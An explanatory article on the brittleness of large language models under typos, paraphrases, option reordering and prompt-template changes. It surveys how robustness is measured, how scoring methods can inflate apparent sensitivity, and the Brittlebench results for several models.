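# Brittleness of large language models under rewording and distribution shift

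## What brittleness is and how it is measured

Brittleness is a large language model's tendency to get a question right or wrong depending on details of the input that should not matter. A brittle model may solve a problem but fail on it after someone misspells a word, rearranges a sentence or adds an irrelevant remark. A robust model stays correct despite such changes. To measure brittleness or robustness, researchers make deliberate changes, called perturbations, to questions with known answers and compare the model's answers before and after.

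A short arithmetic problem can take at least six forms:

| Form | Wording | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? | (18) |
| Typo | A baker fills 4 tryas with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? | No |
| Paraphrase | Four trays hold 12 rolls each. If the baker sells 30 rolls, how many remain? | No |
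| Changed number | A baker fills 5 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? | Yes, to 30 |
| Irrelevant sentence | A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. Six of the rolls are smaller than the rest. How many rolls are left? | No |
| Unfamiliar subject | A silk farmer fills 4 mountages with 12 cocoons each and reels 30 cocoons. How many cocoons are left to reel? | No |

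The typo, the paraphrase and the irrelevant sentence are meaning-preserving perturbations. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. The remark about small rolls meets both conditions, even though it adds a fact about the bakery.

Changing 4 trays to 5 makes a new instance of the same problem. The method stays the same but the answer becomes 30, so a model that still replies 18 has missed a change that matters. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) called this fault overstability and contrasted it with oversensitivity, where a model reacts to a change that doesn't alter the meaning.

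The silk problem needs the same calculation as the bakery problem, but mountages (frames on which silkworms spin their cocoons) rarely appear in ordinary text. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in a test or in use. Shifts vary in degree and overlap with the other categories, since a strange typo is also unlike most training text.

Concern about such shifts predates today's language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) described image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach, because grass had predicted "cow" in the training pictures. A pattern like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it, is called a spurious correlation. Test pictures from the same source cannot expose it. In language models, the spurious correlation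 can be as abstract as a link between sentence structure and topic.

Researchers need to check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases and discarded any that failed either of two automatic checks for equivalence. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining question pairs and judged 92 to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset. The other 2 to 8% could matter because the study's accuracy changes were mostly between 0 and 5%, but its conclusions held under stricter checking.

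### Random and adversarial changes

Random perturbations change the input by a fixed rule, such as swapping two letters in a randomly chosen word, regardless of how the model responds. Adversarial perturbations are found by searching for inputs that make the model fail.

Jia and Liang tested the reading systems of 2017 by adding a sentence to each passage that resembled the question without answering it. For example, a passage about Nikola Tesla's move to Prague in 1880 might be followed by "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Crowdworkers corrected and approved up to five such sentences per question. Adding one of them at random cut the average score of four systems from about 76 to 43 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Adding the sentence each system handled worst cut it to 31.

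Human readers also did worse under the harsher procedure, scoring 92.6 on the originals, 89.2 with a random sentence added and 79.5 when only the worst of the versions counted. Jia and Liang attributed much of the last drop to ordinary slips. Simple arithmetic supports this, since a reader who gets any one version right 95% of the time, with independent slips, gets all five right only 77% of the time. Scores from a search therefore show what a determined opponent can achieve and overstate the errors an ordinary user would see.

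### How text reaches the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or blank space. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until these predictions fit a very large body of text, the training data. Further training teaches it to follow instructions.

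An edit that a human reader would overlook can change the tokens a model receives. A typo may split a familiar word into rare tokens, and a blank line at the start shifts the position of every later token. In *perturber*, a software library of 68 such edits, Tran (2026) lists cases from a set of school science questions in which doubling a space changed a right answer to a wrong one. Swapping one commonly confused word for another had the same effect without changing the number of tokens, so an edit can cause errors without lengthening the sequence. Tran does not identify which property of the edits causes the errors.

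Most tests of these models use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. The tester inserts each question into a prompt template, which keeps the surrounding wording and layout the same. A few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples before the question. Some prompts ask for a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models are trained to produce long chains of thought. Each of these prompt choices also changes the tokens, so a result applies to the model and prompt together.

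Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, can also make a model look brittle by inflating its original score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models, of 34 to 344 million parameters, on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores jumped to their ceiling at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the models solved at most 0.04% of them, no better than models that had never seen the test.

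Those models were too small to do competition mathematics, so everything they gained came from memorisation. A larger model can have both memorised answers and real skill, so it should lose only part of its score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how large that part is. A 7-billion-parameter model whose later training included three passes over six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained only on clean examples.

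### Measuring the change

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The average accuracy drop is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the altered ones, averaged over the alterations. A fall from 90% to 86% is a drop of 4 percentage points.

Worst-case accuracy can mean either a model's accuracy on the worst wording or, more strictly, the share of questions it gets right in every wording. Suppose a model faces ten questions in three wordings and gets 8, 7 and 8 right. Its accuracy on the worst wording is 70%. But if its seven errors fall on five different questions, it gets only the other five right in every wording, so the stricter figure is 50%. Faghih and colleagues report the stricter figure alongside the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording.

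A model's performance can differ greatly between the best and worst wordings of the same request. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave older models everyday requests in eleven equivalent wordings and estimated how often each reply would beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29% across all wordings, 9% on the worst wording of each request and 55% on the best. Chance may account for part of that range, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores falls below their average even when wording has no effect.

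Spread is the accuracy of the best prompt version minus that of the worst. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed it for ten small open models over four prompt versions. On a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, spread ranged from 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B to 91.6 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Testing more versions can widen a spread but never narrow it, so figures from studies with different numbers of versions can't be compared directly. Spread also ignores accuracy on all versions between the best and the worst, a limit that *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) acknowledges. A model that does badly on one format in fifty can have the same spread as one that does badly on half of them.

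A perturbation matters for a leaderboard if it changes the order of the models. Spearman's rank correlation compares the orders before and after the perturbation: 1 means they are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. For n models with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the change in each model's rank. If two adjacent models out of six swap places, the correlation is 0.94, which is a small change unless the swap replaces the top-ranked model.

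Accuracy drop, spread and rank correlation all start from totals, and changes that cancel do not show in a total. If 5 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 5 others go from wrong to right, accuracy has not moved, yet ten answers have flipped. The flip rate is 10%. *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, sets out the arithmetic for questions with two possible answers:

- change in accuracy = (fixed answers − broken answers) / all questions
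- flip rate = (fixed answers + broken answers) / all questions

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of its individual answers change. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate items on a computer screen and found that a change of visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%). Of these, 378 became wrong and 320 became right, so accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Tran found that swapping commonly confused words left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tried, though about fifty of each model's answers changed.

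When a question has more than two possible answers, some researchers count a flip only when the answer changes between correct and incorrect, which is what "prediction flip" means from here on. Others count any change of answer, including a move from one wrong answer to another. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) uses the broader count and finds a flip rate of about 19.5% for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, although Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.

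Faghih and colleagues report that up to 23% of questions change label under paraphrase. This figure needs the same care, because their labels for factual questions are correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a label can change without a change in correctness. On one factual benchmark, GPT-3.5 was right on 9.1% of the original questions and on 6.8% by majority vote over the wordings, yet 21.8% of labels differed. At most 15.9% of questions, the sum of the two rates, can have changed correctness, so the other label changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

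A low flip rate is no proof of quality either, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer never flips.

### Sampling error and repeated answers

A model's accuracy score depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to include. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is then √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n questions. For 90% accuracy on 100 questions, it is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so here it runs from about 84% to 96%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to just under 1 point.

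If the original and altered tests used separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3² + 3²), about 4.2 points, and a drop of less than 8 points could easily be luck. Brittleness tests normally use the same questions in both conditions, so the analyst can measure the change on each question, which is called a paired comparison. The standard error is then √((F − d²)/n), where F is the rate of prediction flips and d is the change in accuracy. For the ten flips in 100 answers, it is 3.2 points. With only two flips, one in each direction, it would be 1.4 points.

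Most systems choose tokens partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt in different ways, which adds noise to evaluations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons between models, and averaging several answers per question reduces it. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

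A flip rate needs a baseline from repeating the unaltered question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) measured this baseline for three recent OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The paper compared asking a question twice in the same form with asking it again after reordering the options.

| Model | Answers that changed on repeating | Answers that changed on reordering |
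|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model whose answers changed measurably more often under reordering than under repetition. Without the middle column, all three models would have seemed sensitive to the order of the options. *Brittlebench* divides the variation in correctness between question difficulty and prompt wording, but it uses a single run per input, so some of that variation may also come from repetition alone.

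Several paraphrases of one question also carry less information than the same number of separate questions, because a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, when estimating error. The correction can be large. On a benchmark that repeats each maths problem in several languages, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when counting every version as a separate question and 1.62 points when grouping the versions of each problem.

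## Changing the prompt template: model weakness or scoring error

In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported that changing only the prompt template could change a model's accuracy by tens of points. Later experiments traced much of that difference to how the researchers had scored the answers. Scoring errors make the test less accurate but, unlike weaknesses in the model, don't affect the people and programs that use it.

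### Early measurements

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* introduced FormatSpread, a program that searches for the best and worst layouts of a prompt. A small grammar defines the layouts. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar also covers capitalization, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. For example, a template with "Passage: …" and "Answer: …" on one line could become "PASSAGE: …" and "ANSWER: …" on two. The wording of the task and the choice of solved examples stay the same.

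Running every layout on every question would take many model calls, so FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem, which involves choosing what to test next without knowing each option's true success rate. It represents each layout's plausible accuracies with a Beta distribution that narrows as results come in. It then uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing one random value from every distribution, testing the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions and updating that layout's distribution. Half of the budget goes to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst.

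The study covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread across LLaMA-2 and Falcon models was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. A search over 320 layouts with GPT-3.5 found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction training did not remove the effect. Layouts that suited one model often did badly with another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, a second layout put the other model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time.

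These spreads were measured with a rule that marked the model correct if it gave the expected answer the highest probability of all the permitted answers, whatever it would have written. The spreads were even larger when the start of the written reply was checked against the expected answer instead.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instructions instead of the layout. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote thousands of paraphrases, and human annotators removed the faulty ones. The tests covered 20 models and 39 tasks, about 6.5 million instances in all. To see whether different templates ranked the models alike, the researchers used Kendall's W. For m templates that each rank n models,

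W = 12Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

where Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder tasks.

Each template was tested on only 100 examples of a task, so chance could change the ranking of closely matched models. Scoring was also strict on the harder tasks, where a reply had to match the expected string exactly.

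Mizrahi and colleagues recommended multi-prompt evaluation: testing many templates and summarizing the scores in a way that suits the purpose. A company tuning one prompt for one product needs each model's best score, while a developer of models may care more about the average. The choice of summary can change how models compare. On the simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5, an older Google model, when each used its best wording, but their averages were lower because they did badly on many paraphrases.

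### Option order and option labels

A multiple-choice template also fixes the order of the options and the label attached to each one. Shuffling the option texts under fixed labels changes both at once, so *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) separated the two. For a question about the largest planet, with two options, its method would give these versions:

| Change | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
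| None | A. Mars | B. Jupiter |
| Labels only | B. Mars | A. Jupiter |
| Order only | B. Jupiter | A. Mars |
| Both | A. Jupiter | B. Mars |

Changing the labels will affect a model that is biased toward the letter A, whatever follows it, while changing the order will affect a model that is biased toward the first line.

Reordering the answer options strongly affected older models' performance. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found performance gaps of about 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark. They suggested that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices, because a bias toward certain positions then determines its answer.

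In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) used MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They rotated each question's options through every position and counted a question as changed if the model did not always choose the same option.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU questions changed | ARC accuracy | ARC questions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
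| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

A few of these changes may be legitimate, because 78 of the MMLU questions include options such as "all of the above", whose meaning can depend on their position. Hanna and Feng also measured each model's accuracy for each position of the correct answer. Asking Llama to reason before answering reduced the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions from 5.6 points to 0.8, but 53.3% of its answers still changed. A model can therefore lose its overall preference for a position and still answer individual questions inconsistently.

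Stronger models are less sensitive to the order of answer options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.7%, with three answers becoming wrong and two becoming right. Frontier models changed 0.5 to 6.2% of their answers, compared with 25 to 30% for small models. The paper attributes the small models' changes to randomness because gains and losses balanced. But they could also balance if the new order helped on some questions and hurt on others. Repeating the unaltered questions, as Park and Lee did with GPT-6.1 Sol, distinguishes between the two explanations.

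### How a scorer can miss a right answer

Log-likelihood scoring is a cheap method for multiple-choice tests in which the model never writes an answer. It has three steps:

1. The scorer gives the model the prompt and reads the probabilities of possible continuations.
2. For each permitted answer, it adds the logarithms of the token probabilities: log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + …, where q is the prompt and a₁, a₂ and so on are the answer's tokens.
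3. It records the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. Some versions first divide each total by the answer's length.

If the permitted answers are single letters, the scorer compares only the probabilities the model gives those letters as its next token. Suppose the right answer is B and the model is about to write "The answer is B." It might give "The" a probability of 96%, A 2% and B 1%. The scorer ignores "The", compares the letters and records A, so the model loses a point for a question it would have answered correctly. The same answer would earn the point under a template that leads the model to begin with the letter.

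*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documented an extreme case. The prompt quoted a reading question with options A to D, then asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. The scorer read only the first position, where "A" had a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². It rescaled those five probabilities to add up to 100% and returned a forecast based on them.

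Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.49 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62. Guo and colleagues recommend checking how much probability a model gives the permitted answers before trusting any comparison between them.

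Another problem with scoring the full text of each option is that it rewards wording that resembles the model's training data. For *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained an English model and a Spanish model on the same documents. On a science test in each model's language, log-likelihood scoring gave the English model 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%. When the models had to write their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The written test was much harder for both models, which could hide a real difference, but a comparison within English gave similar evidence. The researchers' remedy, ParaEval, scores each option by the most probable of up to six wordings. Between models with matched knowledge, it reduced gaps of more than 2 points to less than 1.

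Rigid answer matching compares the model's written reply with a stored answer. In an example from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the stored answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", so an exact match fails. Word-level F1 is more lenient. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the stored answer and R is the share of the stored answer's words that appear in the reply. Only "years" matches, so P and R are both 0.5, and the correct reply scores 0.5 out of 1.

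Earlier comparisons had suggested that the scoring method contributed to the apparent brittleness. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores often misrepresented what instruction-trained models wrote and were more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers were. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-token scores for every model except Mistral, whose first tokens matched its written answers.

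### Replacing the scorer with a model judge

Hua and colleagues tested how much sensitivity would remain without these errors. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, based on paraphrases by GPT-4o. The reply format in one multiple-choice template is "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction begins with "I" instead of an answer letter. The researchers compared conventional scoring with scoring by a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the written reply and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

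On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. A score of 25% is what guessing among four options would produce. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28 under log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 under the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, as the average Spearman correlation between pairs of templates shows:

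| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8, so the order of the models on GPQA still changed often. Adding three proprietary models raised the GPQA correlation to 0.90. Large differences in ability between the two groups could produce that rise even if the order within each group stayed unstable.

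A carefully designed conventional scoring program can work as well as a judge. On MATH, where the program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods.

Older models also scored higher and more consistently with the judge. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02 and mean accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Scoring may therefore explain much of the large spreads FormatSpread reported for the same family, although its tasks and few-shot prompts were different.

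Model judges are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges a pair of equivalent instructions for choosing the better of two replies. GPT-4o-mini made the same majority choice under both instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the easier task of comparing a reply with a known answer, and checked it against three human annotators. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.92 overall but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories.

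The annotators' verdicts also test the paper's main conclusion, that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. The annotators marked replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies came from Gemma-2 for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
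| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

At least one template changed whether the answer was right on 27% of questions. The GPQA figure is based on only 50 questions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 38 to 66%. The MATH templates also used different solved examples, which may explain some of the changes on MATH.

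Such flips can occur even when the standard deviation of total scores is tiny. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so 14% is 164 questions. If each of those answers independently had a 50% chance of being right under every template, the total would have a standard deviation of √(164 × 0.25), or about 6 questions. That is 0.5% of the test, the same as the 0.005 measured for Gemma-2. Scoring error thus explains much of the instability in total scores and rankings, but a person who asks one hard question may still get a different answer by rewording it. *Brittlebench*, however, measured losses of up to 12% in the total scores of frontier models.

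### When a wrong format is a real failure

Rewording can also make a model stop replying in the requested format. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five compact models 150 requests and five variants of each. Some of the original requests called for only a label or a single choice. Only about 22% of the replies to variants of these requests contained the correct label as a whole word. The other 78% fell outside the permitted answers, often as conversational prose. An exact-match scorer would reject all of that 78%, including any replies that expressed the right answer in other words.

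Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured format and content separately. Eight small open models had to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON with a label, a short supporting quotation and a list of three telling phrases. The original prompt and three paraphrases stated the same requirements.

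Qwen2.5-7B returned readable JSON in 98.6% of its replies under the original prompt but in only 31.2% under one paraphrase, even though 94.1% of the labels stayed the same. Chance does not explain the drop, because three runs of the original prompt gave a consistent result on 98.4% of items. Mistral-7B returned readable JSON in at least 96% of its replies under every wording.

One of Qwen's broken replies had the correct label, "Sports", but its three phrases lacked the square brackets that JSON requires around a list. A person would still understand the reply, and a program that searched only for the category name would find it. But a standard JSON parser would reject the reply. That is a real failure for software that needs the data, which would have to retry, repair the reply or lose the record.

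Text before or after a valid JSON object breaks the rule that Maiti and Chowdhury set, but a short script can remove the extra text. A quotation that does not match the article is more dangerous because a parser will accept it. Under the same paraphrase, the share of Qwen's replies that met every requirement fell from 50.3% to 0.7%.

It is a scoring error when the scorer requires a format that the prompt didn't request, or extracts the wrong part of a reply that follows the prompt. If a model will be used in software, a test of it should therefore process replies the way that software will, and report wrong answers separately from replies it can't parse.

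Forcing replies into a fixed structure does not make their content stable. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a fixed response structure to label job tasks by their exposure to automation. Three paraphrases of the instructions, tested on 1,000 tasks, changed 11 to 16% of the labels. Most changes were between neighbouring levels of exposure, which suggests that borderline cases were the most sensitive.

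### Low confidence as an explanation

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed that prompt sensitivity reflects low confidence. They measured sensitivity question by question. If a model answers a question correctly under k of n prompts, its score for that question is the share of prompt pairs that disagree about correctness:

S = k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)/2).

With 12 prompts there are 66 pairs. If the model answers a question wrong under one prompt, its results differ in 11 of those pairs, which gives 11/66, or 0.17. Three wrong answers give 27/66, or 0.41. The model's score is the average over all questions, and Zhuo and colleagues consider it low if it is below 0.1.

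They then measured confidence on a multiple-choice test of common sense. For each question, they took the probability of the model's most likely next token and averaged it over the 12 prompts. In all three models tested, confidence fell as sensitivity rose.

This could happen when a model gives two options similar probabilities. Suppose it gives B a probability of 51% and C 49%. The logarithm of their ratio is ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, so a new template that shifts this quantity by 0.1 towards C reverses the choice. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, the logarithm is 2.94, and the same shift doesn't change the choice. This explanation fits both Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's account of option order and the low agreement on GPQA, the hardest of the science tests that Hua and colleagues used.

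The evidence is a correlation, and the measure of confidence is ambiguous. A low probability for the most likely next token can reflect uncertainty about the answer or about whether to begin the reply with "B" or "The". Zhuo and colleagues also found that adding one solved example made models less sensitive to the prompt. This result fits either explanation, because an example shows a model both how to solve the task and how to format the reply.

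HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, grades a program by running it, so its results are harder to attribute to the wording of the reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had sensitivity scores of 0.14 and 0.15, compared with 0.07 for Llama3-70B, which was less accurate. Llama tended to fail a hard problem under every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved it under some prompts and failed under others. A more capable model can therefore be more sensitive to the prompt, because it sometimes solves problems that a weaker model always fails.

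Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, examined models' internal representations and concluded that small format changes destabilise them, which leads to different predictions. They found that even GPT-4o's predictions varied with format. Their account is compatible with ProSA's, since a change in the internal representation would reverse a close decision more easily than a clear one.

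Confidence would be more useful if a model could predict which wordings it would get wrong. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), using 11,469 questions and nine variants of each. When asked whether it could answer a given wording, Llama-3.1-8B said yes to nearly all of those it could answer, but also to so many others that it was right less than half the time. This result limits the practical use of the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities.

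Some of the variants also changed what the question asked. One replaced "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" with a less specific request for the "geographical location". The expected answer was still Khartoum, so the scorer rejected the vague reply "Sudan's confluence".

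## Typos, added characters and paraphrases: the Brittlebench tests

Romanou and colleagues at Meta built Brittlebench, which applies a fixed set of meaning-preserving perturbations to existing benchmarks. It changes the questions themselves as well as the text around them, while most studies of prompt templates changed only the surrounding text. The researchers tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models near the frontier in late 2025, so the results help test the common assumption that larger models trained on more data outgrow this kind of brittleness.

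### The perturbations and the check on meaning

Brittlebench has four groups of perturbations. The examples here apply one change from each group to an invented question, "Which gas do plants absorb from the air?"

| Group | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"), merged words, split words, extra spaces | Whihc gas do plnats absorb from the air? |
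| Padding | Five spaces, newlines or quotation marks at each end | """""Which gas do plants absorb from the air?""""" |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase | You are a biology teacher. Which gas do plants absorb from the air? |
| Paraphrase | New words, new sentence structure or free rewording | What gas do plants take in from the air? |

The word-level programs introduce far more errors than ordinary typing does. The typo program has a 50% chance of altering each word, and the programs that split or merge words have a 30% chance. Another program adds a run of one to ten spaces after about one character in ten.

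GPT-5, used as a judge, checked 2,400 questions altered by the four changes most likely to damage them: typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. It flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer. Splitting "greater than", for instance, can destroy a comparison. Three expert annotators labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 flagged so few questions, most of the mismatches were presumably questions that the annotators considered damaged. If so, missing information could explain a few points of the losses from these changes.

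GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. About 98% of the annotators' ratings of them were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

The main tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA (logical reasoning). The open models were three sizes of Qwen3 and three Llama models. Every model could reason before answering but had to put its chosen letter inside a tag, the only part the scoring program read.

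### How much accuracy each change costs

Each drop in this table comes from the worst perturbation in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level drop | Padding drop | Augmentation drop | Paraphrase drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
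| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The worst word-level change lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, so model size made little difference there. GPT-5 lost the most to typos (9.32 points), while Claude lost 6.49 to the runs of spaces and only 4.28 to typos. The drops also varied a great deal between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the word-level drop ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These intervals overlap, so it is unclear which of the two is more robust to word-level changes.

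Taking the worst of the six word-level changes also makes them look more damaging than their average does. The average drop across all six is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. GPT-5's average drop across the three kinds of paraphrase is 5.0 points, so most of the apparent gap between word-level changes and paraphrases disappears for that model.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which helps explain why its original accuracy is lower than Qwen3-32B's. Its losses are also oddly uniform. Every change outside the padding group lowered its accuracy by at least 3.5 points, including spaces around punctuation marks, which lowered Claude's by 0.19 points. This pattern could reflect real fragility without reasoning or some difference between the original run and the others, and one run per condition isn't enough to tell which.

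Padding had the most uneven effects. Qwen3-8B lost 16.5 points when the padding was quotation marks but none when it was spaces, and Claude gained 1.5 points with spaces. Some of the largest losses may be scoring errors. With solved examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below what random guessing would score on questions with four or five options. If the padding had only made the model worse at answering, its score would have stayed close to chance, so many of its replies probably lacked a readable answer tag.

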